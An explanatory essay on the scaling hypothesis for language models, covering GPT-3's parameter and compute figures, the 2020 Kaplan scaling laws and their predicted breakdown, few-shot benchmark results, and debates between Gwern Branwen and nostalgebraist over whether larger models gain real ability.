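# The scaling hypothesis for language models, and why GPT-3 went years without a much larger successor

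## What the scaling hypothesis claims and how model size is measured

The scaling hypothesis holds that a simple neural network keeps gaining general ability as its developers make it larger and train it on more data with more computation, and that this needs no new theory of how intelligence works. Neural networks are the layered mathematical functions behind most of today's artificial intelligence. A few researchers held some version of the hypothesis for decades, but it drew wide attention only with language models, the networks that predict text and are now used in chatbots and coding agents.

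The most visible early test was GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes it as mostly absent from GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. No specially trained model had matched the second score without looking anything up.

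Other laboratories did not soon attempt another increase that large, although the gain from GPT-3's was clear. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) checked on 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, and found no new model close to GPT-3's size. None had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model from before GPT-3. Over roughly two years, several laboratories built models of about GPT-3's size, but none repeated the hundredfold jump. Whether GPT-3 has had a much larger successor since then depends on what one counts.

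### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2's tokenizer to split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The tokenizer's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, including common words, fragments of rarer ones and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each entry comes next. To generate text, a program picks one entry according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

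The probabilities depend on the parameters, which start out at random values. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of real text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, is the first and usually the longest part of a model's training. Developers now add later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions, but the GPT-3 scores above came from pretraining alone.

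Loss measures how well a model's predictions fit the text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and about 0.69 when *p* is one half. The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm is base 2. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 entries in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of training, and lower is better. The average cannot fall to zero because no person or machine can predict with certainty how every sentence will continue.

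GPT-3's parameter count of 175 billion follows from the dimensions of its network. GPT-3 is a transformer, a 2017 design that passes each token through a stack of similar layers. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of parameters in such a network as about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion. About 0.6 billion more are in the embeddings, the tables that turn vocabulary entries and positions in the text into lists of values.

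Some researchers leave out the embeddings when they count a model's parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the trends were cleaner without them, while the 2022 Chinchilla study, from Google-owned DeepMind, included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. Embeddings make up less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters, but about a third of the 125 million in the smallest model of the same family. The choice therefore hardly affects comparisons between giant models, but it can distort a formula that researchers fit to small models and then extend to large ones.

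### The computation that training takes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. A short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. The other four come from the backward pass, in which the training program works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. The program computes how the loss responds to the parameters and how it responds to the values each layer passes to the next, and each of these computations takes about as much work as the forward pass.

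GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another, which is usually less than a tenth of the total for models like these.

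Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token. For GPT-3, that is about 350 billion operations for each token it processes or generates. A model with more parameters therefore needs more compute every time anyone runs it, whereas training on more tokens adds compute only once.

### Three meanings of "larger"

A language model's size can mean its total parameters, its active parameters, or its training compute. Total parameters are all the adjustable numbers in the network, and they determine how much memory it needs. Active parameters are the ones the network uses for a given token, and they determine how much computation is needed to process that token. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train the model, and it depends on the amount of training text as well as on the network.

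A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters for every token, so its total and active parameter counts are equal. But parameter count alone does not determine training compute, as a selection from the calculations of Brown and colleagues shows.

| Model | Total parameters | Share active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | all | 2 trillion | 4.26 × 10²¹ |
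| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | all | 300 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 13B | 12.85 billion | all | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10²² |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | half | 1 trillion | 3.30 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | all | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |

RoBERTa-Large, a model from Facebook, has about a seventh of the parameters of GPT-3 2.7B, yet it took nearly as much compute to train because it trained on almost seven times as many tokens. Google's T5-11B has fewer parameters than GPT-3 13B and uses only half of them for any token, but it took over 40% more compute, again because it trained on more tokens.

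The gap between total and active parameters is much wider in a mixture-of-experts model. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Google researchers replaced part of the transformer's layers with a set of alternative versions, called "experts", and added a small router that sends each token to one of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but not the computation per token, so the N in the compute formula has to be the number of active parameters. The researchers hypothesized that the total count matters independently of computation, and they built a model with a trillion parameters, more than five times GPT-3's total.

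So by total parameters GPT-3 had a much larger successor within eight months. It had not been such an outlier by that measure in the first place: Brown and colleagues mention earlier mixture-of-experts models with 100 billion parameters, and they claim a tenfold lead only over previous non-sparse models, that is, dense ones. Branwen refused to count mixture-of-experts models as rivals at all, on the ground that their parameters "do little" and that such a network is more like a few hundred shallow models stuck together. That was an educated guess, with no measurement behind it. It also applies to the designs of its time. In a note added in 2025 to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen remarked that the best mixture-of-experts models had by then become almost unrecognisable as relatives of those from 2021. I would be wary, in short, of any

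 comparison that sets the parameter total of a dense model against that of a mixture-of-experts model.

Size can also be measured by training compute. A hundred times GPT-3's compute is 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a laboratory could use to train a network of 17.5 trillion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, one of 1.75 trillion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or one with exactly as many parameters as GPT-3 on 30 trillion tokens.

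Measured by training compute, GPT-3 now has much larger successors. Our World in Data, using data from the research group Epoch AI, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 3,000 times that of GPT-3. The estimate does not show how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has, because the formula gives only the product of parameters and tokens. About half of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

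### What the hypothesis claims

"Scaling works" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the most modest of them is often taken as evidence for the boldest.

The modest claim is that loss falls predictably with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grow, over more than six orders of magnitude. Because loss can be measured, the claim can be tested. It would fail if someone trained a larger model and its loss came out above the curve.

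A stronger claim is that useful abilities also improve as models grow. Loss curves don't show this, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. A model may lower its average loss without getting better at anything a user cares about, so abilities have to be tested separately. Brown and colleagues ran such tests and found that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. They warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure, and some reading and inference tasks remained hard for the full-size GPT-3.

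The boldest claim is that scale, with simple methods, is enough for general intelligence, meaning roughly the whole range of intellectual work people can do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes the claim as the view that the structure of general intelligence is already latent in the regularities of large and varied datasets, and that a large enough model will extract it. It accepts that the scaling curves are real but rejects the conclusion, arguing that scale amplifies one kind of adaptation and does not by itself turn narrow intelligence into general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise separates whether scaling will keep delivering new capabilities from whether those capabilities will be enough.

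It is possible to accept that enough scale would suffice and still doubt that it matters in practice. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling, possibly until only true randomness was left in the text, and that a model which had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of human abilities. nost's doubt was about how quickly ability would grow with compute. The scaling curves are relevant to the next few years if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but not to any model people will build if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. The fitted curves for loss can't settle this, because they don't measure how much ability improves for a given drop in loss.

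Branwen's essay instead distinguishes between a strong and a weak scaling hypothesis. Under the strong version, once researchers find one scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly to all kinds of problems, they can simply train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. Branwen attributed this view to OpenAI.

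Under the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, networks will also be very large and expensive, but general intelligence needs the right algorithms. Researchers must invent and tune these piece by piece, as if rebuilding a mammalian brain one module at a time. Each piece can scale once someone has found it, and computing power is valuable mainly because it helps in the search. This is an outsider's reading of DeepMind's research, and DeepMind did not describe itself in those terms.

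The two versions lead to different spending decisions. A laboratory that held the weak version could believe every curve Kaplan and colleagues published and still see little reason to train a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, since the money might be better spent looking for a new algorithm.

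## The scaling laws of January 2020 and the test GPT-3 gave them

Researchers had measured regular gains from scale before OpenAI relied on them. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error fell with scale according to a power law, meaning that multiplying scale by a fixed factor always multiplied error by a fixed factor. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. No theory explained how steep the lines were.

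OpenAI was meanwhile enlarging a single design. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes GPT-1, from 2018, as a transformer with 12 layers. It had roughly 100 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion. It trained on 40 gigabytes of text and showed some ability to do tasks it had not trained for, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). That ability was slight. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, GPT-2 answered only 4% correctly. To decide whether a much larger model would be worth its cost, OpenAI's researchers needed to know how loss depends on size.

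### The three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, from one with 768 parameters to several with about 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. They varied the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes, a rough filter for pages that people found worth reading. They set aside 660 million tokens to measure the loss.

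The shape of a transformer hardly mattered. With about the same number of parameters, one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where there was more preceding text to use.

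The main results were three formulas for the loss L, in nats per token:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N, D and C are parameters, training tokens and training compute as before, but C is now in petaflop/s-days. Each formula applies when the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The compute formula also assumes that the developer picks the best model size for the budget and updates the parameters after small batches of text, which wastes the least computation. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents measure how much a developer gains from scale.

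| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

Small reductions in loss required large increases in scale. But the curves were remarkably regular, so a laboratory could use them to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening at the upper end, though they knew this must happen before the loss reached zero. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held or when to trust them.

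Parameters and data also had to grow together. If a developer enlarges the model without adding text, the model eventually overfits, learning accidents of its training text that do not carry over to new text. According to the fitted formulas, a model with eight times the parameters needs about five times the text to avoid this. Hestness and colleagues had found instead that data needs grow faster than model size.

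### The advice to spend on size

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a large model on little text and training a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew as about C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text.

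Larger models learned more from each token, and the smallest needed almost 100 times as much text as the largest to reach the same loss. The usual practice of training a small model until it stopped improving therefore wasted compute. The best use of a compute budget was to train a bigger model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above the value it would eventually have reached. This took 2.7 times as many parameters as training a smaller model to within 2% of its own final loss, but reached the same loss with 65% less compute.

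However, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size could reach the same loss with at most 20% more compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model might be better for a developer who also had to pay to run it.

By this advice, a model trained with a hundred times GPT-3's compute should have about 5 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training text, which is 29 times GPT-3's parameters but only 3.5 times its text. This was the best guidance available in 2020, and it meant that scaling up was mostly a matter of adding parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the advice in 2022 in favour of more text, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* takes its title from the disagreement.

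### Why the laws had to conflict

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their own formulas could not all hold for much larger models. The compute law predicts that loss keeps falling as C^−0.050. Under the data law, a given amount of text sets a minimum loss, however large the model. Because the paper's advice is to add text slowly as compute grows, that minimum falls only as about C^−0.03. The loss predicted by the compute law starts above the minimum but falls faster, so it must eventually drop below it.

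The table works this out from the paper's formulas.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens under the advice | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 130 billion | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 450 billion | 1.49 | 1.58 |

At 100,000 petaflop/s-days the compute law predicts a loss of 1.49 from an amount of text that, by the data law, cannot take any model below 1.58. At least one of the laws must have failed by then. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten either way, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. (Their figure for tokens is about four times the one in the table, which is within that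 margin.)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offered two readings of the crossing. The obvious one was that the laws break down at or before that point. The paper also conjectured that a transformer at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, and that the remaining loss, roughly 1.7 nats per token, is the part of language that nobody can predict. If so, further scaling on text would achieve little.

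GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, about a third of the compute at the crossing. A model with a hundred times its compute would take 364,000, about 36 times the compute at the crossing, so the published laws gave no assurance that such a model would continue the trend. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 post arguing that companies could soon afford far larger models, Andy Jones listed the expected breakdown among the possible obstacles. Jones noted that it would come long before companies ran out of money to spend on compute, and suspected that either the short passages used in the experiments explained it or he had misunderstood the paper.

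### GPT-3's place on the curve

GPT-3 was a deliberate test of these predictions. The contributions list in Brown and colleagues' paper credits Kaplan and his co-author Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using the scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data.

The researchers trained eight models of the same basic design, each on 300 billion tokens. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 60% of the text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from a collection like GPT-2's, books and English Wikipedia. The researchers sampled the better sources more often, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

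GPT-3 had many parameters for its amount of training text by the standards of the time, as the scaling laws recommended, but fewer than the formula called for. Kaplan and colleagues' fit gives a best size somewhere between 300 and 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, depending on the adjustment for batch size.

Brown and colleagues then plotted loss against compute for the eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law continued for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier data, with only small deviations. They allowed that the curve was "perhaps" bending slightly.

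That bend is hard to interpret because only one training run used more compute than the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 270 petaflop/s-days. That run, the full GPT-3, took 3,640. Its slight rise above the line might be the start of the predicted breakdown or a peculiarity of the run. GPT-3 showed that the trend continued up to its own scale, further than many researchers had expected, but it could not show what would happen at the crossing.

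### Few-shot results by size

Lower loss would have been of limited interest had the models not also become more useful. Brown and colleagues tested all eight on several dozen tasks, each with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100. These are some of the scores with many examples:

| Task (percent correct) | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
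|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| SAT analogies | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 51.3 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| ANLI, round 1 (whether one text implies another) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| Restoring reversed words | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Scores on Winogrande and the analogies rose fairly steadily with model size. GPT-3 scored 65.2% on the analogies, which come from an American college entrance exam, above the 57% average of college applicants. In arithmetic, by contrast, accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from less than 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model to about 80% for GPT-3. The jump looks sudden partly because GPT-3 was over 13 times larger than that model and there was no model in between.

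Memorisation cannot explain much of this. When the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in the test, they found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and under 10% on five-digit ones.

The clearest evidence that size helped came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Microsoft's Turing-NLG held the previous record of 68.0%. It was twice the size of an earlier record holder but scored only 1.5 points higher, which had led some researchers to conclude that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, and 86.4% when the prompt presented the task as filling in a blank and included several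 solved cases. The same prompt made the smallest model almost 20% worse, so the ability to benefit from examples also depended on size.

People also found it harder to spot articles written by the larger model. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 people per model a set of short news articles, some by journalists and some by the model. Participants identified the source correctly 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

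GPT-3 was weak on other tasks, and on some of them size had barely helped. None of the eight models could restore a word spelled backwards. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. It also did poorly on several reading tests, including DROP, which requires counting or calculating from a passage. It scored 36.5 out of 100 there, while the best specially trained system scored 89.1. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 71.8, slightly above a specially trained version of the much smaller BERT-Large (69.0) but far below the best system (89.0).

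Many of GPT-3's failures involved comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested that this was because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, while many of the specially trained models could use context from both directions. If so, more scale might be an expensive way to fix a problem that a different network would avoid. They also thought that scaling pure text prediction was likely to hit limits eventually, because the training objective gives every token the same weight, important or not, and the model has no experience of the physical world. They thought developers would have to add something, such as learning from human feedback or from images.

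There are also two reasons to be cautious about the good scores. A bug had left some test questions in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers compared scores with and without the affected questions and mostly found little difference, but they marked the results on two tests as suspect. They also could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognised one it had met in training. It must have learned translation mostly in training. Unscrambling words looks more like learning from the prompt, because GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples and such puzzles are probably rare on the web.

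### What a thousand times more compute would give

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen used the curve from the GPT-3 paper to estimate the loss of a future model. The formula is

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, 3,640^−0.048 is 0.675, which gives a loss of 1.73. For a thousand times as much compute, 3,640,000^−0.048 is 0.484, which gives 1.24, or 28% less. These are values on the fitted line. The 1.73 is not a direct measurement of GPT-3.

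The formula does not work with compute in FLOP. Entering GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP gives a loss of 0.19, which is absurdly low. The loss must be in nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues use. Their compute law, rewritten in the same form, is L = 2.66 × C^−0.050, and it predicts a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3, almost the same as the newer curve. If the 1.73 were in bits, it would equal 1.20 nats, and GPT-3 would have beaten the earlier prediction by about a third, which Brown and colleagues did not report.

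This matters because Branwen's essay claims that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The figure for GPT-2 comes from its perplexity of about 10. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens. Branwen converted the perplexity to a loss with a base-2 logarithm, and log₂ 10 is 3.32 bits. In nats, the loss is ln 10, or 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is 25%, about half of what the essay claims.

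Kaplan and colleagues' parameter law supports the corrected figure, giving a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A halving of the loss would have been astonishing, because under the law it should take about 9,000 times as many parameters, and GPT-3 had 117 times as many as GPT-2.

Even the 25% is only approximate, because the two losses come from different collections of text, and some text is easier to predict. Brown and colleagues report two results that allow a comparison on the same text, without examples in the prompt. Converted from perplexity to nats, they look like this:

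| Text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own kind of web text | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Penn Treebank | 3.58 | 3.02 | 16% |
| LAMBADA, last word only | 2.16 | 1.10 | 49% |

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss on Penn Treebank fell by only 16%. Penn Treebank is a standard collection of text that predates the modern internet, so it is unlikely to have leaked into the training data. The loss on LAMBADA halved, but that test covers only the last word of each passage, and the passages were chosen because a reader needs the whole passage to guess that word. The gain was evidently much larger on some hard predictions than on ordinary text.

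The correction does not weaken the case for scaling, and may strengthen it. Branwen asked what another 30% reduction would bring if a 50% reduction had brought few-shot learning, which makes the next step sound smaller than the last. Measured in the same unit, the two steps are about equal: the last was 25% and the next would be 28%. This comparison does not show how much a step of that size would improve ability.

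A similar problem affects the comparison with people. Branwen wrote that a model with a loss of 1.24 would still fall short of human level, and elsewhere in the essay put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. But the 1.24 is in nats per token. A token in Kaplan and colleagues' data averaged 4.3 characters, so 1.24 converts to about 0.42 bits per character, and GPT-3's own loss of 1.73 to about 0.58. Both are below the human estimate. I would not conclude that GPT-3 predicted text better than people do, because the texts and methods differ too much, but these figures are not evidence that it predicted worse.

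The larger doubt about 1.24 nats is whether the trend continues that far. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to conflict at 1.7 nats, well above that figure, and Branwen added that returns might begin to diminish more sharply. By the data law, a model of any size would need at least about 5.4 trillion tokens of text to reach 1.24 nats. That is 18 times what GPT-3 was trained on, and more than four times what a run of that size would have used under the advice of 2020.

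## From better text prediction to general ability, as argued in 2020

The case for training a model far larger than GPT-3 needed both a forecast of its loss and an argument that better text prediction improves a model's knowledge and reasoning. Branwen made that argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* and called it "the pretraining thesis".

### Easy patterns first, hard ones last

People write about a world in which causes have effects, objects persist and other people have beliefs, and their writing reflects this. A network that learns to predict the writing must pick up some of these regularities. Branwen argued that the network learns them in a rough order, starting with the patterns that reduce its prediction error most.

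| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and how to punctuate | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | a little under 3 |
| Enough word order for some sentences to make sense | about 2 |
| Pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences sound human | 1 to 2 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe GPT-3. Branwen based them on watching small networks that read one character at a time.

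The later gains reduce the loss only slightly, even when they matter a great deal to a reader. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has learned nothing about names and gender gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds 1 bit of loss. A model that gives "she" a probability of 1 adds no loss there. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 0.014 bits per character, within Branwen's limit of 0.02. Other mistakes affect the average even less. Branwen estimated that a story calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead would add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

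Branwen concluded from this that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, they account for almost none of its remaining error. Further progress has to come from abilities such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer will freeze, or keeping track of what each guest at a dinner party believes about the others. Branwen compared this to human decisions, where nearly everyone handles nearly all daily actions equally well, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison.

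This is hard to dispute for perfect prediction, but it is a weaker claim about the next reduction in loss. The error left after grammar also includes names, dates, quotations and obscure facts, which a model can learn to predict by memorising. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 the loss fell by about 0.57 nats per token, or roughly 0.19 bits per character. That is about 14 times the saving in the Janelle sentence, and most text offers such a choice far less often than every 73 characters. The fall was large enough to reflect a lot of new understanding, but it could also have come mostly from memorising.

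Branwen acknowledged this problem two years later. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a GPT model will memorise a huge number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss much more than reasoning, which helps only occasionally. The thesis then depends on how much scale a model needs before it starts learning to reason.

Branwen used human performance to define the end of the process, and asked how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it predicted every string of text as well as a person does. The essay puts human performance at 0.7 bits per character. This is near the low end of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 by asking people to guess upcoming characters.

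A later comparison undermined the use of human-level prediction as a yardstick. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that people did worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B on a collection of web text, both in naming the next token and in perplexity. Both models are less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and neither comes close to human understanding. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models' larger store of general knowledge may explain part of the result, and that good predictors may still be poor at planning. Branwen's condition was stricter because it required the model to match people on every string. But a scaling curve shows only average performance, and a model can beat people on average while still failing on the strings that need thought.

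### Generalising instead of memorising

A large network can store much of its training text, so Branwen had to explain why it would learn to add rather than memorise a list of sums.

Branwen's explanation treats a big network as a collection of many smaller "sub-models", each of which fits the data in its own way. The ones that merely memorise make different errors, which tend to cancel out, and this biases the network towards simple solutions. Early in training, the network still memorises because that is easy, which is what Branwen meant by calling networks "lazy". A short list of sums takes less space than a general method of addition, but the list grows with the data, so at some point the method becomes the simpler way to fit the text. Training may then switch to it quite suddenly. Branwen explained few-shot learning in the same way, arguing that web text contains so many slightly different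 tasks that a general procedure for picking up a task takes less space than a separate solution for each.

Branwen guessed that a network could memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition needs. If so, GPT-3 could have got its perfect score on two-digit addition by memorization, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, so its success with three-digit addition is better evidence that it had learned a method, though not one that worked reliably on longer numbers. Branwen blamed the failures on longer numbers partly on the tokenizer, noting that adding commas markedly improved five-digit addition.

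Some supporting evidence came from outside language. Researchers had trained game-playing networks on CoinRun and Procgen, video games whose levels a program generates. Networks trained on hundreds of levels learned each level individually and got worse at others, while those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. This supports the idea that variety pushes training towards general solutions.

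Branwen's account of sub-models was conjecture about questions that researchers still debated, and Branwen did not identify any sub-models inside GPT-3. The explanation that GPT-2 lacked few-shot learning because it was too small or had not trained for long enough came after the fact.

### Branwen's reasons for doubt

Branwen had long found the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. Computer science has several methods that would produce intelligence given unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Text prediction might have been another such method.

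The essay lists several ways the argument could have failed. The rare passages that call for logic might be so scarce that learning from them would take more text than exists. Models might need to be 100 orders of magnitude larger. The transformer might be unable to represent abstractions and level off at poor performance, or it might keep learning facts forever without learning to reason. In each case, a perfect predictor would still be intelligent, but a model anyone could afford might not get close enough for that to matter.

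Branwen replied that GPT-3 had worked. The argument therefore depended on the claims that GPT-3 could do something GPT-2 could not, and that a further fall in loss would bring more new abilities.

### Was GPT-3 really smarter than GPT-2?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) disputed the first of those readings from the start, arguing in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that GPT-2 had been the real surprise. The evidence for few-shot learning looked thin. On SuperGLUE, one example in the prompt helped, but further examples made little difference, which is odd if the model was learning the task from the prompt.

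The arithmetic results were also hard to interpret, because Brown and colleagues had put 50 solved sums in each prompt. If GPT-3 had learned addition in training, it should not have needed 50 examples. If it instead worked out the rules of addition from the examples, it had a general ability for abstract reasoning, which would be astonishing in a text predictor and deserved a proper test. nostalgebraist proposed inventing new arithmetics in which the symbols follow different rules, and seeing whether the model does almost as well. nostalgebraist was impressed, however, that GPT-3 could use a made-up word correctly after reading its definition, but Brown and colleagues had tried this only a handful of times.

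In the comments, nostalgebraist and a commenter called dxu disagreed about how loss relates to ability. nostalgebraist pointed out that scores on several tasks had nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, while the loss kept falling smoothly. dxu replied that a flat stretch may come just before a jump. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores had stayed level from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters and then risen at 175 billion. nostalgebraist thought this was noise. There was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they could not tell from the data who was right.

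nostalgebraist later withdrew some of the post, including the description of the GPT-3 paper as about the least interesting one imaginable on transformers. The blogger still believed that large transformers were fundamentally like small ones, but admitted having treated this as an established consensus when it was not.

In the 2021 post, nost doubted that ability would grow quickly enough with compute to matter. The usual evidence for fast growth was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought the tests could not show that it was. A prompt tests both whether the model can work out what the user wants and whether it can do it. Larger models are better at both, so a rising score exaggerates the gain in ability. A badly worded prompt can also hide an ability the model has.

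nost preferred to train the model on the task itself, and compared this to putting food at the end of a maze. With prompts alone, GPT-3 had on most tasks only roughly matched a specially trained BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. Either the prompts had hidden most of what GPT-3 could do, or a 500-fold increase in size had achieved very little. nost later added that a method from March 2021 had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, but knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

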